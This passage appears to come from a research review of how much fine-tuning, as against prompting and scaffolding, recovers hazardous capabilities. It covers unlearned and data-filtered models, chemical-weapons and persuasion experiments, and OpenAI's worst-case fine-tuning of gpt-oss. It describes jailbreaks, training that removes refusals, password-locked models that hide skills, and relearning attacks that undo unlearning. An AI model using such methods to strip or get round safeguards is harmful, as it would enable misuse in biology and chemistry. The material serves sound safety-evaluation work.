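Che and colleagues also tested models saved at different stages of unlearning, for a total of 65. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of them. AISI then contributed a private prompt attack that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. All 65 models came from one base model. Each prompt attack used a single message, so the comparison doesn't cover a well-built scaffold.

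*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports an even larger gap between prompting and retraining in a model with 6 billion parameters. The model scored 78.9 before unlearning. After unlearning, it scored 0.03 with prompt attacks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and 78.2 with retraining.

Retraining can restore missing knowledge even when the training data doesn't contain it. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) recovered unlearned WMDP knowledge by retraining models on public articles. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a useful control for such experiments, a model that never saw the forgotten text. That model should not be able to produce the text after training on harmless, separate data. Unlearned models tend to recover the text after such training, which is good evidence that unlearning hid it but left it in the weights.

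### How much an ordinary model hides

The top row of the table bears most directly on the value of fine-tuning. On the original model, from which nobody had tried to remove anything, the best prompt attack added 5 points and the best tampering attack added 1. The gains of 30 or 40 points in lower rows exist because the experimenters had first removed that much. Sixteen training steps are too few to show what a long fine-tuning run could add to an ordinary model, but the original model clearly had no large store of hidden biology knowledge that was easy to elicit.

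Password-locked models have the same limitation, since their makers choose how much to hide. Greenblatt and colleagues built them partly because researchers knew of only a few natural cases in which prompting failed to reach a skill the model had. These experiments can show whether an elicitation method finds a skill that is there, and fine-tuning on good demonstrations does so far more reliably than prompting. They can't show how often frontier models have skills hidden to this degree, so an evaluator who assumed the same gains for ordinary models would be badly misled.

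No such extrapolation is needed for a model that has gone through unlearning. If its developer cites unlearning as a reason to publish the weights, a prompt-only test provides very little information about the risk.

### Knowledge that was filtered out

A developer can also remove hazardous documents from the training data before training, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The model then has much less hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to reveal, so fine-tuning must teach most of what is missing.

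In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. The stronger of their two filters removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark, but had to revise it first because a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and filtering caused no apparent loss of general ability.

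The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. They also passed the control described above, since training on ordinary Wikipedia text left their scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of hazardous material.

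Prompting worked better on filtered models than it had on unlearned ones. Sixteen worked examples recovered more from the filtered models than from those with circuit breaking. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A search tool could therefore supply in seconds some of the knowledge that was hard to restore even with a long training run. The benefit to an attacker may be small, since anyone with the passage could easily answer the questions and a person could run the same search. But an evaluator who fine-tunes a filtered model and never gives it tools would leave out the easier route to that knowledge. None of the safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

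Later work gives very different figures for how much training it takes to undo filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much medical text each model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text as a model that had undergone unlearning. Removing individual medical words and phrases instead raised this to 13 times.

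Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a similar test on models with about 1 billion parameters. Their filtered model caught up after only 0.1 million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies differ in subject, model size and what they count as recovery, so figures for resistance to fine-tuning mean little unless the test is described too. *DETER* counted a model as having caught up when it predicted medical text as well as a small unfiltered model, which a model can do without being able to answer hard questions. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their own method, which interrupts training on filtered data with regular steps that make the model worse at medical text. This model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up on text, and even then it remained worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone.

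Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only about 50 dollars in computing time. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences instead of text. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance, and it cost less than 80 dollars for the largest models, which had 3 billion parameters. They trained only one model of each kind, and they measured prediction on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

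These prices leave out the data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would pay little for them. Text can cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and those were designed to be harmless. Good training data on a hazardous subject would probably be harder to assemble, because few people could write it. An external evaluator with permission to fine-tune a filtered model would face the same shortage, so a failed attempt might reflect the evaluator's dataset more than the model's limits.

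## Side-by-side tests in chemistry and persuasion

An evaluator who has no experts to write training data can sometimes train a model on a stronger model's answers instead. Kaunismaa and colleagues did this in chemistry, and also put answers of the same kind into a prompt. They scored both approaches on the same hazardous tasks, so their study gives a fairly direct measure of how much training adds over worked examples. A much larger set of experiments on political persuasion also compared training with prompting, with people providing the scores.

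### Five thousand answers against twenty

The chemistry comparison used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Kaunismaa and colleagues started from a version with its refusals removed, so refusals probably explain little of the difference between its scores. The test had eight chemical weapons tasks, on subjects ranging from purification to safety precautions, and most required a long written procedure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model from Anthropic, set the upper reference score.

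Fine-tuning Llama on about 5,000 of Claude's answers to harmless organic chemistry questions closed 38.8 per cent of the gap between the two models. The best few-shot prompt, which had 20 examples, closed 17.5 per cent, about 21 percentage points less.

The number of examples in the prompt hardly mattered. Three examples closed 15.4 per cent of the gap and 50 closed 15.6 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points on each figure. Fifty examples took up some 65,000 tokens, and Llama's input limit kept the researchers from trying more. Because the benefit appeared with three examples and then stopped growing, the examples seem to have revealed a skill Llama already had. The first few probably showed it how detailed a good answer should be.

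The 21 points are only a rough estimate of the fine-tuning gain. Kaunismaa and colleagues built the two sets of examples differently and did not filter the few-shot set by length, and they warn that the results are "not perfectly comparable". The comparison also did not include Llama with scaffolding, such as a search tool or a chance to revise its work. Tools might not have narrowed the difference, though. When the researchers put a correct outline of the chemistry in the prompt, scores generally rose, and the fine-tuned model used the outline equally well or better on most tasks.

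Training on Claude's answers helped all four open models in the study. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, closed 24.7 per cent of its gap. Kaunismaa and colleagues ran the few-shot comparison only on Llama 3.3 70B, so nobody knows whether training would have the same advantage over few-shot prompting on the other three.

### How well the grading worked

The researchers could not test the answers by carrying them out, so they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader. They divided each task into a few subgoals, and for each subgoal Gemini compared every answer with several reference answers, mainly on accuracy, detail and whether the steps made sense together. Scores ran from 0 to 8, where 4 meant an answer was as good as the references. The references did not have to be correct, because they served only as a fixed point of comparison.

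This method did much better than the keyword counting that earlier work had used. In one check, the researchers had another model plant realistic mistakes in good answers. Keyword counting caught 10.5 per cent of the mistakes and Gemini caught 50.9 per cent. In a second check, they graded expert-vetted journal procedures for harmless chemicals alongside the models' attempts at the same problems:

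| Source of the answer | Gemini's score (0 to 8) | Share of keywords present |
|---|---|---|
| Published procedure | 4.6 | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.6 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.8 | 40% |

The published procedures scored no higher than Llama's answers when graded by keyword counting, so the fine-tuned model's 61.5 per cent recovery under that method deserves much less weight than the 38.8 per cent.

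Chemical weapons experts then judged 120 pairs of answers to four of the eight tasks. Gemini preferred the same answer as the experts 88 per cent of the time, but picking the longer answer agreed with them 72 per cent of the time, and counting keywords 75 per cent. The researchers changed Gemini's instructions after seeing the experts' comments, and measured the 88 per cent on the same 120 pairs. This probably matters little, since Gemini had already agreed with the experts 87 per cent of the time under the original instructions.

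Agreement on which of two answers is better doesn't show that either would work. One wrong detail can ruin a chemical procedure, and the grader missed about half of the planted errors. If the trained and few-shot versions of Llama made undetected mistakes at the same rate, the comparison would still be fair. But a model that has learned to write as fluently as Claude without knowing as much might make more mistakes that are hard to spot. The 38.8 per cent is best read as a measure of how good the answers looked to a knowledgeable but fallible reader.

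### How much the stronger model taught

Training on Claude's answers might have helped Llama either by adding new chemistry or by bringing out chemistry it had already learned. Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained Llama on several other kinds of material, and the results help distinguish these explanations.

| Training material | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Main set: Claude 3.5 Sonnet on organic synthesis | 38.8% |
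| Main set's subject, with answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |
| Chemistry textbooks | −4.6% |
| The same textbooks, rewritten as questions and answers | −1.7% |
| Second set: Claude 3.5 Sonnet on organic synthesis | 33.7% |
| Second set: organic chemistry without synthesis | 28.6% |
| Second set: biology | 16.9% |
| Second set: inorganic chemistry | 11.2% |
| Second set: inorganic synthesis | 7.4% |

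The textbooks covered school to undergraduate chemistry and provided at least as much text as Claude's answers, so training on more chemistry text was not enough. Rewriting them as questions and answers made no real difference, so the format was not the main obstacle. The textbooks may have contained little that Llama hadn't already learned.

Llama also gained little or nothing from training on its own answers. But the experiments on password-locked models showed that training on poor demonstrations can fail to reveal a skill the model already has, so this result doesn't prove that the skill came from Claude.

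The results for inorganic chemistry are more informative. Claude also wrote the inorganic chemistry answers, in much the same style and at similar length, so they should have been nearly as good at getting Llama to write like a careful expert. But they closed only a third as much of the gap as the organic synthesis answers in the same set, so style accounts for less than half of the gain. The biology figure is less useful here because one of the eight "chemical" tasks was mainly about a biological agent.

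Two other results suggest that training was teaching the model, not only revealing skills it already had. Training on answers from Claude 4 Opus nearly doubled the recovery, with the same student model and subject. Some tasks stopped improving after 500 examples, as one would expect if training was revealing a skill, but others were still improving at 10,000.

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested for new knowledge by checking whether Llama's answers to four of the tasks contained a correct route to the product. They sampled 40 answers per task before and after training. On one task the share with a correct route rose from 0 to 11 per cent, and they conclude that the model had learned something new. But that is only about four answers out of 40, which could be chance, and the model might have given a correct route before training if they had sampled more answers. On another task the share fell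 from 23 per cent to 0, a change far too large to be chance. The evidence is therefore stronger that training erased some knowledge than that it added any. Training also helped least on the tasks that depended most on knowing a correct route.

Any estimate of how much of the gain came from newly taught knowledge is partly guesswork. Training on inorganic chemistry answers produced about a third of the gain from training on organic ones, and few-shot prompting produced a bit less than half of the gain from the main training. If those figures roughly represent what better style and a few good examples can reveal, then about half to two-thirds of the gain depended on thousands of answers about the right subject from a stronger model. Even some of that may have come from knowledge the model already had, since training on organic chemistry may make a model better at using the organic chemistry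 it knows.

Someone who downloads Llama can train it on a stronger model's answers, but evaluators of the strongest model available have no stronger model to use, so the result may not extend to them. The closest match to their situation in the study is training on the model's own answers, which had almost no effect. They would need human experts or a reliable grader to do better.

### Persuasion, measured in people

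*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) measured persuasion by its effect on people's opinions. Its three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, used 19 language models to try to persuade UK adults on 707 political positions. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which brought the participant count to 76,977.

Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked with a model, typically for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 8 percentage points means that the conversations raised average agreement by 8 points on this scale, not that 8 per cent of participants changed sides.

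The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The most basic prompt was an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and it shifted attitudes by an average of 8.34 points. The best prompt was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, and it shifted them by 10.60 points. The 27 per cent improvement in the paper's abstract is therefore a difference of about 2.3 points.

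Some of the more sophisticated prompts did worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the model first draws out a person's views at length, scored 1.5 points lower. The best prompt beat the worst by nearly 4 points, more than any of the training methods added.

### What the persuasion training consisted of

The abstract also reports that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent. Post-training is anything developers do to a model after its first long stage of training, and here it covered two quite different methods.

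The first method was supervised fine-tuning, in which Hackenburg and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points on average, which could easily be chance.

The second method produced the 51 per cent figure. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, the scorer, on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the model in the conversation wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the scorer chose the one to send. The table shows the effect of adding the scorer to each model, in percentage points of attitude change.

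| Model | Without scorer | With scorer | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 | +51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 | +28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 | −3% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (second experiment) | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 | −2% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (third experiment) | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 | +3% |
| GPT-4.5 (second experiment) | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 | +1% |
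| GPT-4.5 (third experiment) | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 | +12% |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 | +7% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 | +8% |

The 51 per cent is the largest of nine results and comes from the weakest model in the table, whereas the 27 per cent for prompting is an average over many models. The abstract puts the two side by side, which makes training look about twice as powerful as prompting, but the averages do not support that. The scorer added an average of 2.32 points to the two Llama models, almost exactly what the best prompt added overall, and only 0.63 points to the closed models from OpenAI and xAI. In the third experiment, which used only closed models, the best prompt added 2.81 points and the scorer 0.80.

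Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the scorer helped the closed models less because their replies were more alike, which left it less to choose from. They also regard their results as a lower bound, since the scorer could choose only among replies to the same prompt. But they averaged its effect over all eight prompts. The fine-tuning gain, as defined earlier, is measured from the best prompt, and the scorer might add less there.

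More importantly, this method never changed the weights of the model doing the persuading, so it counts as scaffolding, even though the scorer itself was trained. The researchers could use it on GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 without access to their weights, and an external evaluator could do the same with ordinary API access and enough data to train a scorer. The 51 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that evaluators need a right to fine-tune. The only part of the study that tested task-specific fine-tuning of the persuader found almost no gain. Reinforcement learning on the scorer's judgements might have achieved more, but the researchers did not try it.

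Imitation worked very well in chemistry but very badly in persuasion, which is odd because the smaller Llama model was again learning largely from a stronger one. GPT-4o had held most of the conversations from which the researchers chose their examples. One possible reason for the difference is that a chemistry answer contains facts the model being trained lacks, while any language model can already give the arguments for a higher minimum wage. The examples may also have been noisier than they looked. A participant's opinion can change a lot because they were ready to change it, and a model learns very little from imitating the AI's side of such a conversation.

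Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, reached a different result with supervised fine-tuning. They had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues. Texts that Llama 3.1 8B produced after fine-tuning on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts it produced before. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments had no measurable additional effect.

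That result is hard to compare with the others because the researchers had already fine-tuned the baseline model on conspiracy websites. They did this because the supposedly refusal-free version of Llama still declined to write persuasively. They trained it to give an honest opinion, whereas the instructions in the next stage asked for more persuasive text, so some of the difference may come from the instructions. This smaller study may also not have been sensitive enough to measure persuasion well. GPT-4 did no better in it than a neutral text, while a single written message from GPT-4o had an effect of about 6 points in the Hackenburg experiments.

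Ordinary developer updates can have a larger effect than any of this deliberate training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, whose details are not public. A persuasion score for the older version would have been badly out of date within eight months, whether or not the evaluator had fine-tuned the model.

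### Facts, and how many of them were true

The most persuasive conversations contained many checkable claims. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect about 0.3 points larger, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in that effect between all experimental conditions. This fits the success of the prompt that asked for facts.

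The number of claims explains much less of the scorer's effect. With the Llama models, the scorer raised the average number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the scorer added. This estimate is crude, because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not hold for the scorer, but it suggests that the scorer mostly selected for something other than the number of claims.

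Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 per cent of all claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The costs of the different methods varied a great deal:

- The fact-heavy prompt cut the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5 in the second experiment.
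- The scorer cut it by about 2 percentage points for the Llama models and had no clear effect on the closed ones.
- Supervised fine-tuning raised it by almost 5 points.

So the prompt reduced accuracy more than any training designed to increase persuasion did. The inaccurate claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

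The researchers also estimated what a determined campaigner could achieve by combining the best model, prompt, training and personal information about the listener. The estimated effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. The estimate does not isolate how much of the effect came from training.

### What each kind of score can establish

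Model grading let the chemistry researchers run many controls that would have been unaffordable with human judges, since their expert trial cost more than 20,000 dollars for only 120 pairs of answers. Those controls provide some evidence about where the gain came from. But the scores describe only text, and the study could not test the assumption that a better-looking procedure makes a person more dangerous. A trial of people doing harmless laboratory work with and without the model would come closer to testing it.

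The persuasion experiments measured the effect directly in randomly assigned people, so no grader had to guess whether a message would work. But the estimates were noisy. With about 4,000 conversations, the second experiment estimated the scorer's effect on closed models with a standard error of roughly 0.5 points, too large to detect the average effect of 0.63. The third experiment halved that error with almost 18,000 conversations. Few evaluators could run an experiment that large for every version of every model, and a comparison between training methods with a few hundred participants will usually be inconclusive.

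Human responses also don't show what happens outside the survey. The participants were paid, and unpaid people may not spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained, but people who change their stated opinions may not change their behaviour.

### Whether persuasion counts as a dangerous capability

Developers have disagreed about whether to track persuasion as a dangerous capability. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked it alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the tracked categories and left it to usage rules and other policies. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The threshold covers systematic and substantial changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes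 settings that are likely to result in severe harm. A 10-point shift on a policy question in a survey would not meet it without further evidence of harm.

A threshold based on comparison with human experts would be easier to test, and prompting alone would already have crossed it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the fact-heavy prompt from the earlier work but no persuasion training. In the first of four experiments, the AI systems beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. In another, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

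Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The test showed that these models could out-argue skilled people in text without fine-tuning, which could only have made the margin larger.

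## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The chemistry and persuasion researchers mostly worked with models that other organisations had already released. A developer about to publish a model's weights has a more urgent reason to train the model for harm, because it can't recall the weights if someone else later does the same. OpenAI faced this situation in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion parameters that reasons at length before answering. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and they did not publish the trained copies.

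OpenAI designed the study to find an upper limit on harm, not to compare training with prompting. In biology, though, it scored several versions of the model, each with one more change than the last, so readers can estimate how much each change added. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Biology training added between 0.3 and 4.6 percentage points on each of four tests. In cybersecurity, any gain from training was too small to distinguish from chance.

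### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist training data, and a computing budget of about seven figures in US dollars. This attacker could train a finished model much further but could not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That budget is generous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At an illustrative price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, that is 4.2 million dollars, also a seven-figure sum, so an attacker near the top of the assumed range might be able to pay for the computing time of the whole run. A lack of expertise and data, and the cost of failed runs, would be more likely to stop them.

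OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss is what Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation, with OpenAI's researchers acting as the attacker. They were probably more capable than almost any real attacker, since they used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They also noted that a novice could not easily have assembled some of the datasets.

Most of the training was reinforcement learning. To remove refusals, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. In the biology run, they also trained it to search the web while reasoning and to answer biology and chemistry questions from public benchmarks and OpenAI's private collections. In response to a recommendation from METR (2025), which reviewed the method, they also trained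 it to find mistakes that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted into laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity run used capture-the-flag challenges.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The researchers did not train gpt-oss specifically for it. OpenAI tested the original model and a version without refusals on software engineering and AI research tasks, and gpt-oss clearly fell short of the threshold. The researchers thought a little more training was unlikely to change that, since the model had already trained on many such tasks, but they did not test this.

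### Biology scores with each ingredient added

The researchers used four main biology tests. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists rarely write down. Another asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model grades them against a rubric. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its 52 procedures are not available online and come from scientists with PhDs who had used them in their own work.

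The table gives the scores that Wallace and colleagues reported, in per cent. The first row is for a near-final version of gpt-oss, whose scores may differ slightly from those of the released model. The last model is o3, a stronger closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold. Its scores are for a version with refusals removed and a browser available. The expert figures come from OpenAI and the paper.

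| Version | Tacit knowledge | Free response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before this training | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, browsing, biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
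| Human experts | 63 to 80 | about 20 | 42 to 54 | 36.4 |

In the table's expert ranges, the lower figure for ProtocolQA is the median expert's score. The higher figure, 54 per cent, is the 80th percentile in the paper but an expert consensus in the model card. For tacit knowledge, the lower figure is the score of an individual expert at the 80th percentile, and the higher figure is the score of the experts' most common answers.

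Wallace and colleagues plotted 95 per cent confidence intervals, some several points wide. By a rough calculation, a model that answers 52 questions once each and gets a quarter of them right has a 95 per cent interval of about 12 points either side of its score. With 108 questions, the interval is about 8 points either side. Averaging over repeated attempts narrows these intervals, and comparisons between versions are more precise than the intervals indicate because every version answered the same questions. Even so, a difference of 1 or 2 points on either troubleshooting test could easily be chance.

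Subtracting each row for gpt-oss from the one below it gives the contribution of each ingredient, in percentage points:

| Ingredient | Tacit knowledge | Free response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | −1.0 | +62.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 | +14.6 |
| Browsing | +8.4 | +4.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 | +4.2 |
| Biology training | +0.3 | +4.6 | +2.6 | +1.1 | +2.2 |

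Biology training therefore produced about a tenth of the total improvement. That share depends heavily on the free-response test, which dominates the average for refusals.

Once the original model stopped refusing the free-response questions, its score rose from 0.0 to 62.5, about three times the experts' approximate score, so most of the knowledge must have been there before the biology run. One of the paper's charts shows the free-response score climbing past the expert level during that run, and someone who saw only that chart could easily conclude that the training had supplied the knowledge.

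The original model never refused a question on ProtocolQA, so removing refusals could not get it to answer more of them. Its score fell by 4 points after refusal removal, or about four questions, which could be chance or slight damage from the extra training. The absence of refusals also makes the original model a fair baseline for this test, and the fully trained version beat it by only 1.7 points.

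### How much of this counts as a fine-tuning gain

The improvement in the browsing row is hard to attribute to either scaffolding or training. A web browser is a tool, so giving one to a model is scaffolding, and gpt-oss could already use one before the study. But OpenAI also trained the model to browse better, and some of the improvement may come from that training. The average gain from training is 2.2 points if none of the improvement does, and a little over 6 points if all of it does, measured from the version with only its refusals removed.

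The lower figure is probably closer to the fine-tuning gain as defined earlier. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to anti-refusal training and "the browsing tool". A developer might train any model to search the web before releasing it, and an evaluator with a helpful-only model that browses well would get the benefits of that training without changing the weights.

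Even the 4.6 points on free response may overstate how much biology the model learned. Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, helped write both the free-response test and a dataset used in the training, so the model may partly have learned which kinds of answers score well. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gryphon also helped write the tacit-knowledge test, and biology training raised that score by only 0.3 points.

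The two troubleshooting tests are more informative because the researchers aimed training data directly at finding mistakes in procedures. Early experiments had shown that gpt-oss lagged furthest behind experts at this task. After the extra training, it was still far behind them, and behind o3. Biology training closed about 19 per cent of the remaining gap to o3 on ProtocolQA and 14 per cent on TroubleshootingBench. According to the paper's text, the trained model scored a point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, but o3 is ahead in both the plotted scores and the model card.

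Biology training did not move any score past an expert level. On tacit knowledge, the original model scored above the individual expert and below the expert consensus, and training did not change that. On free response, removing refusals was enough to take the model past the experts. On the troubleshooting tests, every version scored below the experts. OpenAI would have seen the same results relative to experts if it had tested only a helpful-only version with a browser.

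The researchers also tried using more computing power per question by having the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer. This did not improve its scores. The method can correct occasional mistakes, but not a mistake the model makes most of the time.

### What halving the biology data did

OpenAI had filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. If this had left large gaps in the model's knowledge, an attacker might have gained a lot by filling them. To check for such gaps, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability that had been trained on about twice as much biology data. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well on biology.

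This result is very different from that of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtering left their models at about chance on a biology benchmark. The comparison with o4-mini is good evidence that training on half as much general biology did little harm to these scores. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the filter for hazardous text, because OpenAI had reused that filter from GPT-4o, and gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways too.

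Wallace and colleagues cautiously infer that an attacker might not get quick results from training gpt-oss on more biology text. They did not try this training, and elsewhere in the paper they list it as something that could have raised the scores. Many harmful capabilities depend on knowing facts, and reinforcement learning is a slow way to teach facts that a model has never seen. A thorough test of the worst case would have included training the model on the documents that had been filtered out of its training data.

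### Cybersecurity

The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its performance on them. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges at high school, college and mixed levels. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could also use a browser. OpenAI used the model's score on Cybench, a separate public benchmark, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

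Solutions to public challenges are often online, so the researchers had o3 search for websites that had them and blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained a challenge's hidden string or name, except for a few names that were ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser.

Training slightly raised the score on the professional challenges, but the new score was within the confidence interval for the original model's score. According to OpenAI, the trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. A challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so the original model's score already included many retries.

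The intervals on these scores are too narrow. Wallace and colleagues calculated them by resampling the attempts at each challenge, which accounts for chance variation between attempts but not for which challenges happened to be in the test. They also used the 5th and 95th percentiles, which normally give a 90 per cent interval, but labelled it 95 per cent. Wider intervals would make a moderate gain harder to rule out, though they would not strengthen the evidence for one.

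Browsing contributed almost nothing. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use the browser in 74 per cent of attempts, and it found something helpful in only 4 per cent.

The researchers then tried three other approaches, none of which added more than 4 points:

- They fine-tuned gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a precursor to o3. When this did not help, they had gpt-oss reword the examples first, in case the unfamiliar style was the obstacle, and that did not help either.
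- They had the model propose several possible next actions at each step and pick the best, which is a form of scaffolding. Scores rose slightly.
- They measured how the share of solved challenges grew with the number of attempts.

It is surprising that imitation failed on cyberattacks, because training on a stronger model's answers closed more than a third of the gap in chemistry. One difference is that a chemistry answer is a single piece of text, while a cyberattack is a chain of decisions that each depend on what the computer just returned. A model that copies a successful attack may still respond badly when its own attempt goes differently, and successful examples contain fewer recoveries from error than a struggling model needs.

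### The number of attempts an attacker would need

To estimate how far retrying could go, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their scores, where k is the number of attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how alike the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each retry adds less to the chance of success. For example, if p were 5 per cent, 12 attempts would give a 46 per cent chance of success when α is 1, but only 16 per cent when α is 0.5.

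They estimated from the fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. This is an extrapolation and could be well off. It still suggests that defenders should worry more about attackers who can fail hundreds of times unnoticed, such as someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computers. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

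### No success on the cyber ranges

The hardest tests were five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where the model must chain several steps into a complete attack. Four were rated easy and one medium. No model, including o3 and the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, completed any of them without hints.

The two documents give conflicting accounts of how models performed with hints. The paper implies that they had some success, while OpenAI reports that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". The conflict doesn't affect the main result, but it makes it hard to tell how close gpt-oss was to completing a scenario.

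When every model scores zero, the test can't show whether training helped. A trained model might complete four steps of a five-step attack and the original only two, but both would score zero. OpenAI also ran only 30 trials for each evaluation, and 30 failures in a row on one scenario are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent. Failing 150 times across five equally hard scenarios would lower that upper limit to about 2 per cent.

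### Why cybersecurity training added so little

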